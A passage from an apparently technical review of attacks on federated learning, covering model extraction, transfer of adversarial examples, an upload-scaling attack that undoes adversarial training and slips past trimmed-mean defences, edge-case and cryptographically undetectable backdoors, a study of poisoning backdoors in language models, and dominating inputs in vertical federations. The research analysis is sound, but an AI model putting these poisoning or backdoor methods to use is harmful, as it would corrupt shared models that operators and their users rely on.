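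These studies show that encryption alone often fails to protect a model when the attacker owns the phone. They do not settle the matter for systems like Gboard, because they extracted models that apps use for prediction and did not test training software. Li and colleagues are probably right that extracting a model takes more work than training a substitute on data the attacker already has, but a determined attacker only has to extract each version once.

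Tsiatsikas and colleagues make the stronger claim that federated learning makes it much harder to extract a full model because it splits the model among the participants and protects it with aggregation protocols. This is wrong for FedAvg, which sends the whole model to every chosen client. Secure aggregation, the best-known protocol of this kind, hides each client's update from the server but does not hide the global model from the clients.

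An operator could try to hide the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a phone's processor that even the owner cannot read. Avent and colleagues warn that many phones may lack one, or have one too weak for training. Even if the model were perfectly hidden, the owner could still query it thousands of times on her own phone, where no stateful detector would monitor her, and train a substitute on the outputs. In one study that Tsiatsikas and colleagues review, researchers collected outputs from ten real apps in much this way, and their attacks succeeded 67 per cent of the time.

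The easier it is to extract models from phones, the less an attacker gains by joining a federation that ships its finished model in a public app, because anyone who installs the app can extract the model without taking part in training. An attacker gains more by joining when outsiders never receive the finished model, as with the hospitals that keep theirs on a server.

A copy of the model also doesn't give the attacker control over the input to the victim's model. Huang and colleagues regard this as a major obstacle on phones, where the user normally supplies the input. If a patient photographs her own skin for an app that looks for cancer, an attacker would have to alter the photograph on her phone or change what the camera captures. A spammer doesn't face this obstacle, because she writes the message that the victim's filter classifies.

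## How well do attacks carry over without the victim's exact model?

An attacker who cannot copy the victim's model can still make adversarial examples on another model and hope they transfer. If her app hides the federated model, she can train a substitute on her own data. If she has an old version of the model, or one she has adapted to her data, she can make them on that model. In experiments on these cases, the share of attacks that transferred ranged from about 3 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

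### Why an attack on one model works on another

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a simple formula for the effect of a transferred attack. Let g be the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the input, and ĝ the same gradient for the substitute. The attacker doesn't know g, so she moves the input in the direction of ĝ, as far as her Euclidean budget ε allows. For a small change, the result is:

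rise in the victim's loss ≈ ε · ‖g‖ · cos(ĝ, g)

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. An attacker with the victim's model always has a cosine of 1, so the cosine is the share of the white-box effect that transfers.

Suppose an input has two pixels, the victim's gradient is (3, 4), with length 5, and ε is 0.1. A white-box attack raises the loss by 0.5. If the substitute's gradient is (4, 3), the cosine between the two gradients is 24/25, or 0.96, and the transferred attack raises the loss by 0.48. If the substitute's gradient is (4, −3), the cosine is 0 and the transferred attack does not change the loss.

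A substitute model can be useful even if its gradient has a small cosine with the victim's. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 1/√3,072, or 0.018, with the victim's gradient. If the substitute's gradient has a cosine of 0.2, its attack raises the victim's loss about 11 times as much as random noise of the same size.

Under the maximum norm, the attacker uses only the signs of the substitute's gradient. The attack transfers better when more of these signs match the victim's, especially at pixels where the victim's gradient is large. In the example, (4, 3) has the same signs as (3, 4), so the attack would transfer in full.

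Demontis and colleagues tested whether attacks built on a substitute model also fooled the victim model, using classifiers that told handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the substitutes on different images from the victims and never queried the victims. Substitutes trained on 1,180 images worked about as well as those trained on 5,900. Simpler, strongly regularised models made better substitutes on average because their gradients are more stable. The task was easy and the models were small, so attacking a large image classifier may require a substitute trained on far more data.

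The formula describes one small step, while most attacks take many. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) compared the gradients of tens of pairs of models during multi-step attacks and found that the gradients within a pair tended to become less alike after the first few steps.

A low cosine between two models' gradients also doesn't guarantee that an attack will fail to carry over. According to *TRS* (2021), the gradients can be at right angles almost everywhere while the models' decision boundaries lie very close together, so a change that crosses one boundary may also cross the other. Low transfer is guaranteed only if the models are also smooth, meaning their gradients change slowly from one input to the next.

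An attacker wants a substitute model that is smooth and has gradients similar to the victim's, but these aims can conflict. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained substitutes with different perturbation budgets. Attacks transferred better from substitutes trained with a small budget than from an ordinary model, but a large budget made them transfer worse. As the budget grew, the substitutes became smoother, but their gradients became less similar to the victim's.

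The same pattern appears among clients of a federation. Kim and colleagues measured how far clients' gradients diverged on CIFAR-10, with 0 meaning that they coincide. The average was 0 under FedAvg, 0.78 under the personalised method FedEM and 1.31 for models trained locally. Attacks between clients succeeded less often as the gradients diverged further.

### A substitute trained on a client's own data

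The attackers in the study by Li and colleagues take part honestly until training ends. They then pool their data and train a substitute model on it, without inspecting or querying the federated model.

The main experiment divided the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures into 100 equal IID parts, so each client had 500. The victim was a federated ResNet50, and the attack was PGD with ten steps and a budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm. Li and colleagues measured success by the transfer rate:

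transfer rate = pictures that fool both models / pictures that fool the substitute

Both counts include only pictures that the two models classify correctly before the attack. Suppose both models classify the same 700 of 1,000 pictures correctly, the attack fools the substitute on 600 of those, and 450 of the 600 also fool the victim. The transfer rate is 450 out of 600, or 75 per cent. This is a sensible measure of the threat, because the attacker can test her pictures on the substitute and discard those that fail.

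The transfer rate was about 3 per cent with one client's data, 58 per cent with ten clients' and about 90 per cent with twenty. Li and colleagues then improved the substitute by starting from a network already trained on ImageNet and using data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures. This raised the rate to 36 per cent with one client's data, 48 per cent with two clients' and over 80 per cent with seven to ten. When they replaced PGD with the stronger AutoAttack, three clients' data were enough to exceed 80 per cent.

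The benefit of augmentation seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that four common kinds of augmentation made substitutes worse. But a substitute trained on only 500 pictures is inaccurate, and more varied pictures may help it more than they harm its gradients. Most of the gain may also have come from the network trained on ImageNet, since Li and colleagues report results only for the two changes together.

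The amount of data the attackers hold seems to matter more than the number of malicious clients. When the same pictures were divided among only ten clients, a single attacker had 5,000 of them and achieved a transfer rate of over 60 per cent, close to the 58 per cent that ten attackers achieved together in the larger federation. Two attackers out of ten reached 90 per cent. One dishonest hospital in a small federation may therefore be as dangerous as many dishonest phones in a large one.

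These rates may be higher than a typical federation would see, because the data were IID and even one client had examples of all ten classes. A client with pictures of only two classes could not train a useful ten-class substitute on them. ImageNet also contains many photographs of the kinds of object in CIFAR-10, and an attacker on a medical federation may not find a starting point so similar to its data.

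Whether the attacker needs to have joined the federation is less clear. Li and colleagues found that a substitute trained on pictures from a similar source worked less well than one trained on the victim's own training pictures, and that a substitute trained on CIFAR-100, which has different classes, was ineffective. However, Demontis and colleagues' substitutes worked well without any of the victim's training data. An outsider with enough pictures of the right kind could probably make up for not having the originals.

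An outsider who can query the victim could also label her pictures with its answers. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, this worked slightly better than the basic attack with the same amount of data. However, matching the data of one client took 500 queries, which a stateful detector might notice.

### Does it matter how the substitute was trained?

The substitutes described so far were trained centrally, with all the attackers' data in one place. Li and colleagues also used federated models as the source of attacks and compared every combination of source and victim. They stopped training both kinds of model at the same clean accuracy: 90 per cent for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, 75 per cent for a smaller convolutional network and 55 per cent on ImageNet200. The table gives the transfer rates.

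| Attack made on | Victim | ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | Small network, CIFAR-10 | ResNet50, ImageNet200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated model | Federated | 99.83% | 76.32% | 95.60% |
| Federated model | Centralised | 97.67% | 71.84% | 86.74% |
| Centralised model | Federated | 71.94% | 56.59% | 54.00% |
| Centralised model | Centralised | 91.48% | 68.19% | 83.13% |

Attacks made on a federated model transferred best to both centralised and federated victims. Federated training may therefore not protect the victim, even though attacks from a centralised model to a federated one transferred worst in all three experiments. An attacker can train a federated model on a single computer by dividing her data among simulated clients and averaging their models. When Li and colleagues did this, the transfer rate kept rising as they added data and reached 99 per cent. With centralised training, it peaked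 and then fell to about 70 per cent.

The attacker doesn't need to know how the real federation divided its data either. Substitute models trained on a different random division did about as well as those trained on the victim's own division, though the test had only four repetitions and could have missed a small difference. Kim and colleagues provide some independent support. Their outside attackers also used a separately trained FedAvg model and nearly always succeeded on CIFAR-10, even though the clients' data were non-IID.

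On ImageNet200, 95.60 per cent of the adversarial examples that fooled one federated model also fooled the other. The perturbation budget was 2/255, and people in the bird survey did poorly at spotting changes that small, so these attacks don't always need a visible change.

### How useful is an old copy?

A phone that took part early in training holds an outdated version of the model. Li and colleagues tested this case with a model trained for about 75 epochs, or passes through the data. Attacks made on the versions from epochs 20, 40 and 60 transferred to the final model at rates of 89.98, 91.45 and 94.66 per cent, respectively. An attacker who can open a copy from about a quarter of the way through training may therefore need little else to attack the final model.

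The comparison lists a puzzling transfer rate of 91.48 per cent for a white-box attack on the final model. By the paper's definition this should be 100 per cent, because the source and the victim are the same model. The figure is identical to the rate between two centralised models in the table above, so it may have come from there. The comparison also counts the federated model's training in epochs rather than rounds, which is odd. The results for old copies are plausible, but they need repeating on a federation that trains for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

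### Are federated models harder to fool?

Li and colleagues claim that federated models are more robust than centralised ones with the same clean accuracy. Earlier work had found little difference. *FAT* (2020), a paper on adversarial training in federated learning, calls the two equally vulnerable, and *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning* (2023) calls them equally fragile.

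The evidence for the new claim comes from white-box attacks on ResNet50 models. The table shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent. "Matched" means training stopped when both models had about the same clean accuracy.

| Data set and training | Stage | Federated | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | Matched | 90.29 / 0.05 | 90.20 / 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | Full training | 92.31 / 0.02 | 95.24 / 0.40 |
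| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Matched | 80.05 / 36.44 | 81.23 / 23.27 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Full training | 81.05 / 39.11 | 89.46 / 46.09 |
| ImageNet200, ordinary | Matched | 55.03 / 13.42 | 55.05 / 3.68 |
| ImageNet200, ordinary | Full training | 60.59 / 15.68 | 65.79 / 8.41 |
| ImageNet200, adversarial | Matched | 50.18 / 38.31 | 50.04 / 31.20 |
| ImageNet200, adversarial | Full training | 54.92 / 41.13 | 55.59 / 32.84 |

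On CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, both models were too weak for the difference to matter. After full adversarial training, which is the stage an operator choosing between them would compare, the centralised model was better on both clean and attacked pictures. The federated model had been ahead earlier in training, at 36.44 to 23.27 per cent on attacked pictures, but it was closer to finished. Its clean accuracy was then 80.05 per cent, only one percentage point below its final level, while the centralised model still had eight points to gain.

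The ImageNet200 results support the claim better. There the federated model kept its lead after full training. With adversarial training, the two finished models differed by less than one percentage point in clean accuracy but by more than eight in robust accuracy. The attack was PGD with only ten steps and no random restarts, so a stronger attack might reduce the gap. For now, these results suggest that federated training can make a model somewhat more robust on some data, but not that it does so in general.

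### The number of clients, uneven data and averaging

Li and colleagues also varied the federation's settings and attacked it with adversarial examples made on a centralised model. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings, to measure how the transfer rate related to each setting. The correlation is 1 if the transfer rate always rises as the setting increases and −1 if it always falls.

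With ResNet50, the transfer rate fell when the data was divided among more clients (correlation −0.63) or made more uneven. One way to make the data uneven was to limit how many classes each client could have, and the transfer rate rose with that limit (correlation 0.80 with 10 clients and 0.76 with 100). Another was to draw each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, where a smaller α gives a more uneven mix. The transfer rate rose with α (0.59). It fell when some clients had far more pictures than others, but this relationship was weaker (−0.44).

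The smaller network gave similar results for the number of clients (−0.83) and the limit on classes (0.45 and 0.67). But its transfer rate was almost unrelated to α (0.07) and to differences in how many pictures clients had (0.05). The effect of uneven data therefore depends on the model and the kind of unevenness.

Averaging more clients in each round had a more consistent effect. The transfer rate fell as the number of clients rose, with a correlation of −0.79 for ResNet50 and −0.83 for the smaller network. The correlation was nearly as strong when the substitute model had only 30 clients' data, and the decline also appeared with three other ways of combining updates. Li and colleagues suggest that operators select more clients in each round as a defence.

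A strong correlation of this kind shows that the transfer rate moves in a consistent direction, but the change may be small. The tests also used only substitute models trained centrally. More clients, more uneven data and more averaging all make federated training less like centralised training, so these substitutes become a poorer match for the victim's model. An attacker who trains a substitute in a simulated federation might see a much smaller drop in transfer rate. Operators also wouldn't want uneven data, since *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning* reports that it greatly reduces clean accuracy.

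Li and colleagues' supporting mathematics is unconvincing. They derive a lower bound on the cosine between the two models' gradients and argue that transfer decreases when this bound falls, but the cosine itself can stay the same when the bound falls. The bound also grows without limit as training continues, although no cosine can exceed 1. The proof assumes that the model's excess loss, compared with the best possible model, is at least as large as a certain product of parameter sizes. This assumption fails at the optimum, where the excess loss is zero but the product is not. Finally, the bound rises as more clients take part in each round, so by the paper's own reasoning averaging should make transfer easier, whereas the experiments found that it makes transfer harder.

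Their second theorem shows that averaging the outputs of independently trained models reduces error. FedAvg instead averages the parameters of models that are not trained independently, since all clients start each round from the same model. The experiments are better evidence about averaging than either theorem.

### When attacker and victim start from the same model

*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can read her own local model. The federation uses FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that penalises each client for moving far from the global model during local training. The attacker and the victim receive the same global model at the start of a round, then each trains it on their own data. The attacker uses her version to make an adversarial example x′ and sends it to the victim,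 whose version is slightly different.

Xiong and colleagues ask how far apart the two models' losses on x′ can be. Let w_A and w_V be the parameters of the attacker's and the victim's models, and y the true label. They assume that the loss is Lipschitz continuous, which means that it can't change faster than some constant ι times the change in the parameters:

|L(w_A, x′, y) − L(w_V, x′, y)| ≤ ι · ‖w_A − w_V‖

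We still need to bound the distance between the parameters. This distance is zero at the start of the round, and each step of local training can increase it in two ways.

- The clients have different shares of each class, so their data pull the models in different directions. This adds at most η · G · D, where η is the length of a step, G is the largest gradient for any class, and D is the total difference in class shares.
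- Once the models differ, they compute different gradients even on the same data. This multiplies the existing distance by at most b = 1 + ηγ − ημ, where γ limits how fast the gradient changes with the parameters and μ is the strength of the FedProx penalty.

If p_A(c) and p_V(c) are the shares of class c in the two clients' data, then D = Σ |p_V(c) − p_A(c)|, summed over the classes. After m steps, the result is:

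difference in loss ≤ ι · η · G · D · (1 + b + b² + … + bᵐ⁻¹)

The theorem as printed differs from this in two respects. It adds up the class differences without taking absolute values, and that sum is always zero. If the attacker's pictures are 80 per cent cats and 20 per cent dogs and the victim's are 30 and 70 per cent, the differences are −0.5 and +0.5, which cancel. With absolute values, D is 1. The theorem also has a plus sign before the final factor, although the proof multiplies by it. (The version here simplifies the original slightly by using one value of G for all the steps.)

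The bound can show that an attack will transfer. Suppose a classifier has ten labels, the attacker's loss on x′ is 5 and the bound is 1. The victim's loss must then be at least 4, so under the usual cross-entropy loss the victim's model gives the true label a probability of at most e⁻⁴, or about 2 per cent. The most probable of ten labels always has at least 10 per cent, so the model must misclassify x′.

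The bound cannot show that an attack will fail. If the bound is 10, the victim's loss could be anywhere from 0 to 15, and it might still be 5. So very different data remove the guarantee that the attack will transfer, but they don't give the victim any protection. The bound can also quickly become too loose to be useful. If η is 0.01, b is 1.01, and G and D are both 1, the parameters can be at most 0.10 apart after 10 steps and 1.7 apart after 100, but the limit rises to about 21,000 after 1,000 steps.

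The proof also implicitly assumes that the average gradient for a class is the same at every client, so it covers clients with different numbers of cat images but not clients whose cat images look different.

In the experiments, the loss tended to differ more when the class shares differed more, with Spearman correlations of over 0.4 on one data set and over 0.5 on the other. The attack also succeeded much less often when the models' parameters were further apart. Yet undefended models had almost no protection in the tests. Xiong and colleagues trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and SVHN for 400 rounds and attacked them with four methods, each with 100 steps and a budget of 8/255. The models classified between 88.67 and 97.78 per cent of clean pictures correctly with IID data, and between 75.56 and 95.34 per cent with non-IID data. Accuracy under attack was below 1 per cent in every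 case.

This is compatible with the finding of Li and colleagues that uneven data reduce transfer. Their substitute had never shared any parameters with the federated model, so differences in training could push the two apart throughout the training period. Under FedProx, the server returns the attacker and the victim to the same parameters at the start of every round, so uneven data can separate them only during a few passes of local training. The attacks also had 100 steps instead of ten. Xiong and colleagues report the results only as "below 1 per cent", so uneven data could have had a slight effect that doesn't show. They also don't specify how uneven the data were in these tests, although they list three settings of α from 0.1 to 1.

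Differences between clients' models seem to protect clients more when they last beyond a single round. In Kim and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, victims had a robust accuracy of 13 per cent under FedEM, where each client keeps its own mixture of models. That attack used only ten steps and a different kind of budget, so the advantage over FedProx may be smaller than it looks.

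## What can participants do by shaping training or supplying part of the input?

A client who trains honestly can exploit only the weaknesses a model already has. But FedAvg averages whatever parameters the clients upload, so a dishonest client can also try to add new weaknesses. In vertical federated learning, where the parties hold different facts about the same people, a dishonest party can also manipulate the part of the input she supplies to every prediction.

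### Undoing a model's robustness

Operators can make a federated model harder to fool by having each client add adversarial examples to its training data. *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a new attack, ARU, that lets a few clients undo this protection. The paper is by the same group that measured attacks between clients.

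The attackers want a model that works well on ordinary inputs but fails on adversarial ones. Suppose one of them already has such a model, with parameters R. If she simply uploads it, the server averages it with the uploads of 39 honest clients, and it has little effect. She therefore exaggerates the difference between R and the current global model G:

upload = G + γ · (R − G)

Her weight in the average is 1/γ, so with 40 equally weighted clients, γ is 40. If a parameter is 0.50 in G and 0.52 in R, she uploads 0.50 + 40 × 0.02 = 1.30. Near the end of training the honest clients barely change the model, so they upload about 0.50 each. The average is then (39 × 0.50 + 1.30)/40 = 0.52, the value in R.

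The table shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent. A single client carried out each attack. There were 40 clients in total for CIFAR-10 and CelebA, 50 for CIFAR-100 and 20 for Fake News.

| Data set | Ordinary FedAvg | With adversarial training | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3 / 0.6 | 80.5 / 42.7 | 85.0 / 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.9 / 0.7 | 41.5 / 10.6 | 38.9 / 0.4 |
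| CelebA | 80.1 / 0.0 | 80.9 / 51.6 | 82.2 / 0.1 |
| Fake News | 78.2 / 5.0 | 72.8 / 38.0 | 78.6 / 5.6 |

The attack removed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training had added. It also raised clean accuracy on three of the four data sets, so an operator who watched only that figure would think training was going well.

This single attacker had an unrealistic advantage, because R was a model that a whole federation had trained without adversarial examples. Kim and colleagues therefore show how a small group can make its own non-robust model. The attackers take the robust global model, alter their pictures with PGD and label each one with the wrong class the model assigns it. They then train the model for a few rounds on these pictures and a few more on clean ones. The model soon loses its robustness, even when only one to five clients take part. If the group is small, the model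 also becomes less accurate on clean pictures, because it overfits the few that the group has. This method worked poorly on Fake News, but three of the 20 clients could train a non-robust model from scratch.

A value of 1.30 among 39 values near 0.50 is easy to spot. The trimmed mean, a common defence, discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. When it discarded two from each end, the CIFAR-10 model kept a robust accuracy of 42.3 per cent. The attackers can respond by moving the model a fraction of the way towards R in each round. If five of them upload the same value and the server discards two from each end, at least three copies remain in the average. After 20 rounds of this slower attack, robust accuracy was 1.1 per cent. Discarding four from each end left it at 12.0 per cent, but ten attackers reduced it to 1.0 per cent against that defence.

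Taking the median of the uploads instead of the mean largely stopped the attack unless more than half the clients were malicious. But a server that takes medians has to see each client's upload, which gives up some of the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide.

An unhardened model helps every later attacker, including outsiders who took no part in training. Their attacks are also harder to see, because attackers can succeed with smaller changes to the input than they would need against an adversarially trained model.

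### Backdoors on rare inputs

A backdoor makes the model err only on inputs the attacker has chosen. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) chose genuine but rare inputs, which they call edge cases. For example, they taught a CIFAR-10 classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and a tweet sentiment classifier to label praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. Hardly any honest clients have such examples, so their training does little to correct the error, and an ordinary test set is unlikely to reveal it.

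An attacker who can't alter the training software mixes edge cases with ordinary data and trains as usual. One who can alter it trains on the same mixture but applies PGD to the model's parameters instead of to a picture, repeatedly pulling them back to within a fixed distance of the last global model so that the upload is not suspiciously large. The attacks worked when 0.5 to 1 per cent of clients were malicious, and they got past several defences, including limits on the size of uploads. Stricter filtering also removes honest clients whose data are unusual.

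The paper also proves, under mild conditions, that a model with adversarial examples can be given backdoors. Robustness to backdoors would therefore require robustness to adversarial examples, which nobody has achieved. Suppose a model has two weights, (2, −1), a positive score means "cat", and a picture is (1, 1), which scores 1. An evasion attacker changes the picture to (0.5, 1.5), which scores −0.5, so the model answers "dog". A backdoor attacker instead changes the weights to (1.25, −1.75), which gives the original picture a score of −0.5. Another picture, (1, −1), scores 3 with either set of weights. In general, the smaller the change an evasion attacker would need to make to the input, the smaller the change a backdoor attacker needs to make to the parameters.

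With a backdoor of this kind, the input is a real, unaltered photograph, so it contains no perturbation for a person or a detector to find, and any trace is in the model. Wang and colleagues prove that finding backdoors is NP-hard, so no known method finds them quickly in every case, though many actual backdoors may be easy to find. They also argue that gradient-based searches are unlikely to find a backdoor confined to extremely rare inputs. Neither result shows that a client with a small share of the average can install the backdoor she wants.

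### Adversarial examples as training data

Attackers can also use adversarial examples to damage the training itself. In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning Based Signal Classifiers*, Wang, Sahay and colleagues (2023) studied receivers that jointly learn to recognise how a radio signal was encoded. In each round, the malicious receivers apply FGSM or PGD to the new global model to alter their own recorded signals, then train on the altered signals. These do more damage than signals with ordinary random noise, and they look normal to anyone who inspects the data.

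This attack closely resembles what honest clients do in adversarial training, and it exploits the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training can cause. It aims to lower the shared model's accuracy for everyone, so its success, unlike that of ARU, is visible in clean accuracy.

The paper's own defence runs every receiver's model on a small set of signals kept by the server and excludes models whose outputs differ too much from the others'. With this defence, the federation reached about 74 per cent accuracy with IID data and 63 per cent with non-IID data. Older defences reached 52 and 39 per cent when the server did not know the number of attackers or when they had started.

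### How many clients can an attacker control?

These attacks may need more clients than an attacker is likely to control. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), which has two co-authors from Google, estimated realistic shares for federations of phones. An attacker who only falsifies data might control up to 0.1 per cent of the clients. One who alters uploads has to break into each phone's software, and might control 0.01 per cent. Earlier papers had assumed up to 25 per cent, which would be 250 million of Gboard's roughly one billion installations. Even 0.01 per cent would be 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at the study's price of about $25 each. The attacker would also have to pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app.

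At these shares, attacks meant to lower overall accuracy did limited damage even when the server simply averaged the uploads. On CIFAR-10, falsified data reduced accuracy from 86.6 to 85.1 per cent, and altered uploads reduced it to 82.9 per cent. On Purchase, a data set about shopping, falsified data reduced accuracy from 85.4 to 85.3 per cent, and altered uploads reduced it to 76.4 per cent. The paper reports inconsistent results for FEMNIST, a handwriting data set. Its introduction gives losses of 2 points for falsified data and 10 for altered uploads, but its detailed results give about 5 and 2.

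The losses shrank further with a defence that takes very little computation, in which the server scales down any upload whose change to the model exceeds a set limit. In the ARU example, a limit equal to the size of R − G would cancel the 40-fold exaggeration, so the attacker would move the model only a fortieth of the way. With this defence, accuracy fell by less than one point in most tests, even when 1 per cent of the clients were malicious.

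Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the weakness of the attacks to how the server samples clients. If it picks 50 clients per round and 0.01 per cent are malicious, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker. But their experiments used 25 to 50 clients per round, and real systems can use up to 5,000, in which case about 39 per cent of rounds would include an attacker. They also found that larger rounds made altered uploads more damaging under plain averaging, so their mild results for that method may not hold at full scale. The risk is lower if the operator limits the size of uploads.

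The study also measured only the loss of clean accuracy, which an edge-case backdoor or ARU is designed to preserve. It therefore gives no direct evidence about those attacks, though its estimates of the share of clients an attacker can control still apply. The attacker in *Attack of the Tails* controls 0.5 to 1 per cent of clients, which is at least five times the estimate for falsified data and at least 50 times the estimate for altered uploads.

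In a federation of 40 hospitals, however, a single dishonest member makes up 2.5 per cent of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider altered uploads unlikely there too, because such organisations sign contracts and maintain their software professionally. They also found that falsified data had no effect in this setting. But these measures protect mainly against outsiders, and a technician who runs a hospital's training software already has access to it.

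### Backdoors that no test can find

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable, but their proofs assume that the attacker controls the whole training process. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses as its main example a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest company can keep a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application to get the answer it wants.

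One method works on any model and relies on a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a check to the model that looks for a valid signature in the least important digits of the application. The model changes its answer only if the check finds one. As long as the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the key can query the altered model and find even one input on which it differs from the original. This guarantee does not cover a bank that can read the model's parameters.

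A second method passes that inspection too, for certain networks with one hidden layer. Training these networks starts from random numbers, which the company draws from a secretly skewed distribution. The company then runs the agreed training program honestly on the agreed data. To detect the skew, the bank would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. For one kind of network, these problems involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

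If a company can plant an undetectable backdoor in a training method that produces robust models, a bank that uses the resulting model can't rely on any robustness test. The backdoored model has an adversarial example for every input, but no efficient program can tell it from a robust one. So no efficient test could pass every robust model and fail every vulnerable one.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that Goldwasser and colleagues did not show that the key gives its holder more power than other people have. In Goldwasser and colleagues' lattice-based construction, the backdoor is hidden, but the key gives its holder less power, since someone without it can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples with an ordinary evasion attack.

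The newer paper proves a real advantage for the holder of the key, and its backdoor is undetectable even to a test with unlimited computing power. The advantage applies to a different kind of example, in which the input changes but the output hardly does. The network's first layer multiplies the n input numbers by random weights to produce a shorter list of m numbers, and training never changes these weights. The trainer picks a secret pattern z of +1s and −1s, then draws each row of weights so that its product with z is almost zero. For instance, with z = (1, −1, 1, 1) and the row (0.5, 1.2, 0.3, 0.4), the product is 0.5 − 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0. Adding z to any input therefore barely changes the first layer's output, so the output of the whole network barely changes either.

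The proof requires whole-number inputs and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it gives two results:

- No test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one with an advantage greater than √(m/n).
- The key produces outputs closer together than any efficient program could manage without it, by a factor of 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)), where β measures how much the later layers distort distances. This part assumes that lattice problems are hard.

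Both results require n to be much larger than m. The paper's demonstration uses a network for pictures of clothes, with n = 784 and m = 256. The first limit is 0.57 at these sizes, which rules out very little. The factor is about 8/448 even if β is 1, so it guarantees no advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues call the demonstration a proof of concept and leave exact estimates for such sizes to later work.

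They also tested single layers with 100 inputs. With 10 outputs, the secret pattern produced a total of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search programs got no lower than 0.03. The trainer had made the products so small that the proof of undetectability no longer applied, though the researchers think it plausible that no efficient test would detect anything.

### Could a client plant one of these?

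In a federation, mainly the server has this kind of control. It chooses the initial parameters, including any random layer that training leaves fixed, and it publishes the finished model. An ordinary client controls none of this, so these proofs have little bearing on what it can do. They matter more to the other members when one hospital or an outside supplier runs the server.

A dishonest server could add the signature check at the end of training, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that it would survive further training by gradient descent. It is an open question whether skewed starting numbers would also survive further training, which the clients do for many rounds in FedAvg. The members could also generate the random numbers jointly, using a procedure that works if at least one of them is honest.

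A result in the opposite direction applies to clients who only falsify data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a backdoor triggered by inputs that satisfy a secret rule, which the attacker teaches the model only through the labels of training examples. If the training program can learn the rule from 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 such examples can run the same program and learn it too, so a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model. In tests on four language models, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from the defender.

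The defender in this argument needs full access to the model and a good supply of known trigger inputs, but may have no such inputs before the first attack. The argument also doesn't cover clients who manipulate their uploads directly, and neither kind of proof settles whether those clients can keep a backdoor hidden.

### When each party supplies part of the input

In vertical federated learning, an attacker may not need to interfere with training. Suppose a bank and an online shop jointly decide whom to lend to. The bank knows each applicant's income and debts, and the shop knows what the applicant buys. Neither shows its records to the other. Each runs its own part of the model and sends its result to a coordinator, which combines the two results.

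In the simplest case, the coordinator adds a number from the bank to one from the shop and approves the loan if the total is above zero. The bank's number ranges from −4 to 4 and the shop's normally from −2 to 2. An applicant with bad debts gets −3 from the bank and 1 from the shop, so the coordinator refuses the loan with a total of −2. If the shop finds an odd combination of purchases for which its part of the model returns 5, the total is at least 1 whatever the bank sends. The coordinator then approves every applicant whose record the shop replaces with that combination.

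Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *ADI*, call these adversarial dominating inputs. They used gradients to find them, as an evasion attacker does. But while an ordinary adversarial example has to fool the model on one complete input, a dominating input has to produce the attacker's result for many possible values of the other party's features, which the attacker can't see. Some federations pay each member according to how much its data contributed to the predictions, so the attack can also cost the other party money by making its data contribute almost nothing.

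The usual perturbation budget matters less here because the bank never sees the shop's records and the coordinator receives only the number 5. The coordinator could notice that 5 is outside the normal range, so a careful attacker would look for the smallest number that still determines the outcome in most cases.

With more than two parties, an outsider has to choose which of them to corrupt. If there are 16 and she can corrupt three, there are 560 possible groups, and the best one depends on how much weight the model gives to each party's features. *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler who has to find the best of many slot machines by playing them. The attacker tries a group and uses the result to update her estimate of how often it succeeds. A group that has succeeded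 in one of two attempts may still be better than one that has succeeded in eight of ten, so she has to keep testing groups she has tried only a few times while mostly using those that have done well. Trying every group 20 times would take 11,200 attacks. The method avoids many of these by quickly dropping groups that are unlikely to be the best.

The estimates of realistic attacker shares are not reassuring in this setting, because one dishonest party out of two is half the federation. But the bank knows who its partner is, and if loans that the shop's data favoured go unpaid unusually often, the shop is the obvious party to investigate.

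## How many people and devices are exposed in practice?

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, has roughly a billion installations and the best published figures of any federated system. It is hard for a stranger to attack because its input is mostly what the phone's owner types. Strangers can more easily supply input to models that screen payments or recognise road signs, but most published evidence of federated training for those uses comes from experiments.

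### Google's keyboard

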